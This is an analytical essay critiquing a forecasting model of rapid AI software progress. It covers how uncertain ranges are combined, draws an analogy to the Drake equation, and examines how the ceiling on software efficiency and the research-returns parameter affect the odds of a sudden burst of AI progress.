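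For the seven learning gains, the median is a billion (10⁹) whether the errors are independent or match. Shared uncertainty can greatly raise the mean factor, which is about 54 billion if the errors are independent and about 4 trillion, or 4,300 times the median, if they match. In the matching case, half of the mean comes from the top 3% of outcomes (own calculations from the uniform ranges). An "expected gain" reported as a factor therefore depends mostly on a guess about the very top of the range. The median, or the mean in OOMs, is much more useful, particularly since Forethought's simulation measures progress in OOMs.

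The difference between a mean and a typical outcome is central to a well-known argument about extraterrestrial life. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. People usually use a single number for each factor and get a large answer, which makes it puzzling that we haven't detected any other civilisations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that this puzzle comes from treating very uncertain factors as if they were known.

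Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with nine made-up factors whose product is the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 as a point estimate for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21% of cases. The mean is still 100 civilisations, but the median expected number is only about 9 (own calculation).

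Their estimates for the real equation have the same pattern. They gave six of the factors log-uniform ranges, which are uniform in OOMs like the ones above. For the rate at which life begins, they used a bell curve in log space with a standard deviation of 50 OOMs. The mean was 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, while the median was 0.32. There was a 52% chance that the expected number was below one.

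One factor accounts for most of that result. Even when Sandberg and colleagues set all the others to the most optimistic values in the literature, they found a 41% chance that the expected number was below one. "More data" plays a similar role on Forethought's list, although its range of 4 OOMs is far narrower. A product of many independent factors tends towards a bell curve in log space, but Sandberg and colleagues note that seven factors aren't enough when one has such a wide and oddly shaped distribution.

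They also picked a published estimate for each factor at random, regardless of who had made it, multiplied the picks, and repeated this many times. The published totals spanned 11 OOMs, but the low tail of the recombined totals spanned more than 30. Davidson could do the same with his interviewees' separate guesses to show how much of the 4–14 range comes from disagreement among them, though this would miss any error they all share.

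Forethought follows the main advice by using ranges throughout, but it combines the end points of those ranges instead of the distributions. Sandberg and colleagues treated their factors as independent in the main analysis, which is also an assumption. They tested two ways the factors might be linked, such as life spreading between planets, and found a modest effect.

### What the ceiling does to the forecast

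The headroom estimate affects the forecast because it sets the ceiling in Forethought's simulation, which counts 1 OOM of effective compute as a year of AI progress. Using its headroom estimate of 6–16 OOMs, Forethought found a 57% chance that at least three years of progress would happen within one year and an 18% chance that at least ten would.

In his rerun, Davidson raised the upper end of his range for gains beyond the brain from 10 to 16 OOMs, 2 more than the corrected sum, in case some of his ranges were too low. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' progress rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%. The chance of 15 years' progress in four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

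The reason lies in how the simulation slows down near the ceiling. It uses a number r for the returns to research, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up while r is above 1 and slows down once it is below 1. Forethought draws the starting value from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Each doubling of software then lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is H OOMs away and software has improved by x OOMs,

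r = r₀ × (1 − x/H)

where r₀ is the starting value. Progress therefore stops accelerating at x = H × (1 − 1/r₀). The table gives that point for several ceilings (own calculation).

| Distance to the ceiling | Acceleration ends, r₀ = 1.2 | Acceleration ends, r₀ = 2.4 | Acceleration ends, r₀ = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 1.0 OOMs | 3.5 OOMs | 4.3 OOMs |
| 11 OOMs | 1.8 OOMs | 6.4 OOMs | 7.9 OOMs |
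| 16 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs | 9.3 OOMs | 11.6 OOMs |
| 22 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs | 12.8 OOMs | 15.9 OOMs |

Three years' progress needs only 3 OOMs, well below even the lowest ceiling of 6. It also needs little acceleration. Forethought assumes that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress, so three years' progress from software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. If ASARA makes software progress more than six times faster and the pace holds steady, this takes less than a year. Forethought's median for this initial speed-up is 8X. Raising the ceiling slows the decline in r, but that makes little difference over only 3 OOMs.

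A ceiling drawn from 6–16 OOMs has a 40% chance of being too low to allow ten years' progress. Davidson's rerun implies a range of 6–22 OOMs, which lowers this to 25%. That change alone would raise a 15% chance to about 19% (own calculation: 15% × 75/60). The rest of the increase presumably comes from r falling more slowly, which gives progress longer to accelerate.

One reader separated these effects using Forethought's online version of the model. With no ceiling, the chance of ten years' progress in one year was about 60%. It was also about 60% with the ceiling kept but r set to its top starting value of 3.6. With r held constant until software hit the ceiling, the chance was 33%, close to 60% of 60%. Ten years' progress therefore requires both good returns and a distant ceiling. The gradual decline in r cuts the chance from 33% to 18%.

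That decline is an assumption with little evidence. Forethought says returns might worsen long before software gets near the limit, or might hold up until software is within an OOM of it. Davidson suspects the rule is too generous in some cases. If r starts at 4 and the limit is 15 OOMs away, the rule keeps progress accelerating for about 11 OOMs (own calculation), but he thinks there is a good chance that r would drop below 1 after only a few.

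The table compares ceilings from different ways of combining the ranges. The last two rows use the seven gains without Forethought's cut, first as listed and then after removing every overlap among the algorithm gains (own calculations, with uniform ranges).

| How the ceiling is calculated | Middle 90% (OOMs) | Chance above 10 OOMs | Chance above 15 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's uniform 6–16 | 6.5–15.5 | 60% | 10% |
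| 2–6 plus 4–10, independent | 7.5–14.5 | 67% | 2% |
| 2–6 plus all seven gains, independent | 10.0–16.0 | 95% | 15% |
| 2–6 plus the four gains left after overlaps, independent | 7.5–13.5 | 60% | 0.2% |

Drawing the two gaps independently slightly raises the chance that ten years' progress is possible but makes very high ceilings much rarer, so it should have little net effect on the forecast. Overlap between the gains matters more, because it lowers the chance of a ceiling above 10 OOMs from 95% to 60%, which happens to match Forethought's own figure.

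The rerun probably understates how much a higher ceiling matters, because the ceiling also affects the starting returns. Forethought first estimated r at 1.7, then lowered it to allow for software progress before ASARA arrives. It assumed that limits were about 10 OOMs away, so each OOM of progress would lower r by 0.17, and three OOMs by 2030 would lower it to about 1.2. If the limits were 13 OOMs away, each OOM would lower r by only 0.13, and r would start at about 1.3 (own calculation). Progress would then accelerate for 23% of the way to the ceiling instead of 17%.

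A higher ceiling should therefore go with better starting returns, but the simulation draws the two independently. Ten years' progress needs both, so drawing them as correlated would make that much progress more likely. In the reader's rough version, where each has a 60% chance, the chance of getting both is 36% if they are independent and 60% if they always occur together.
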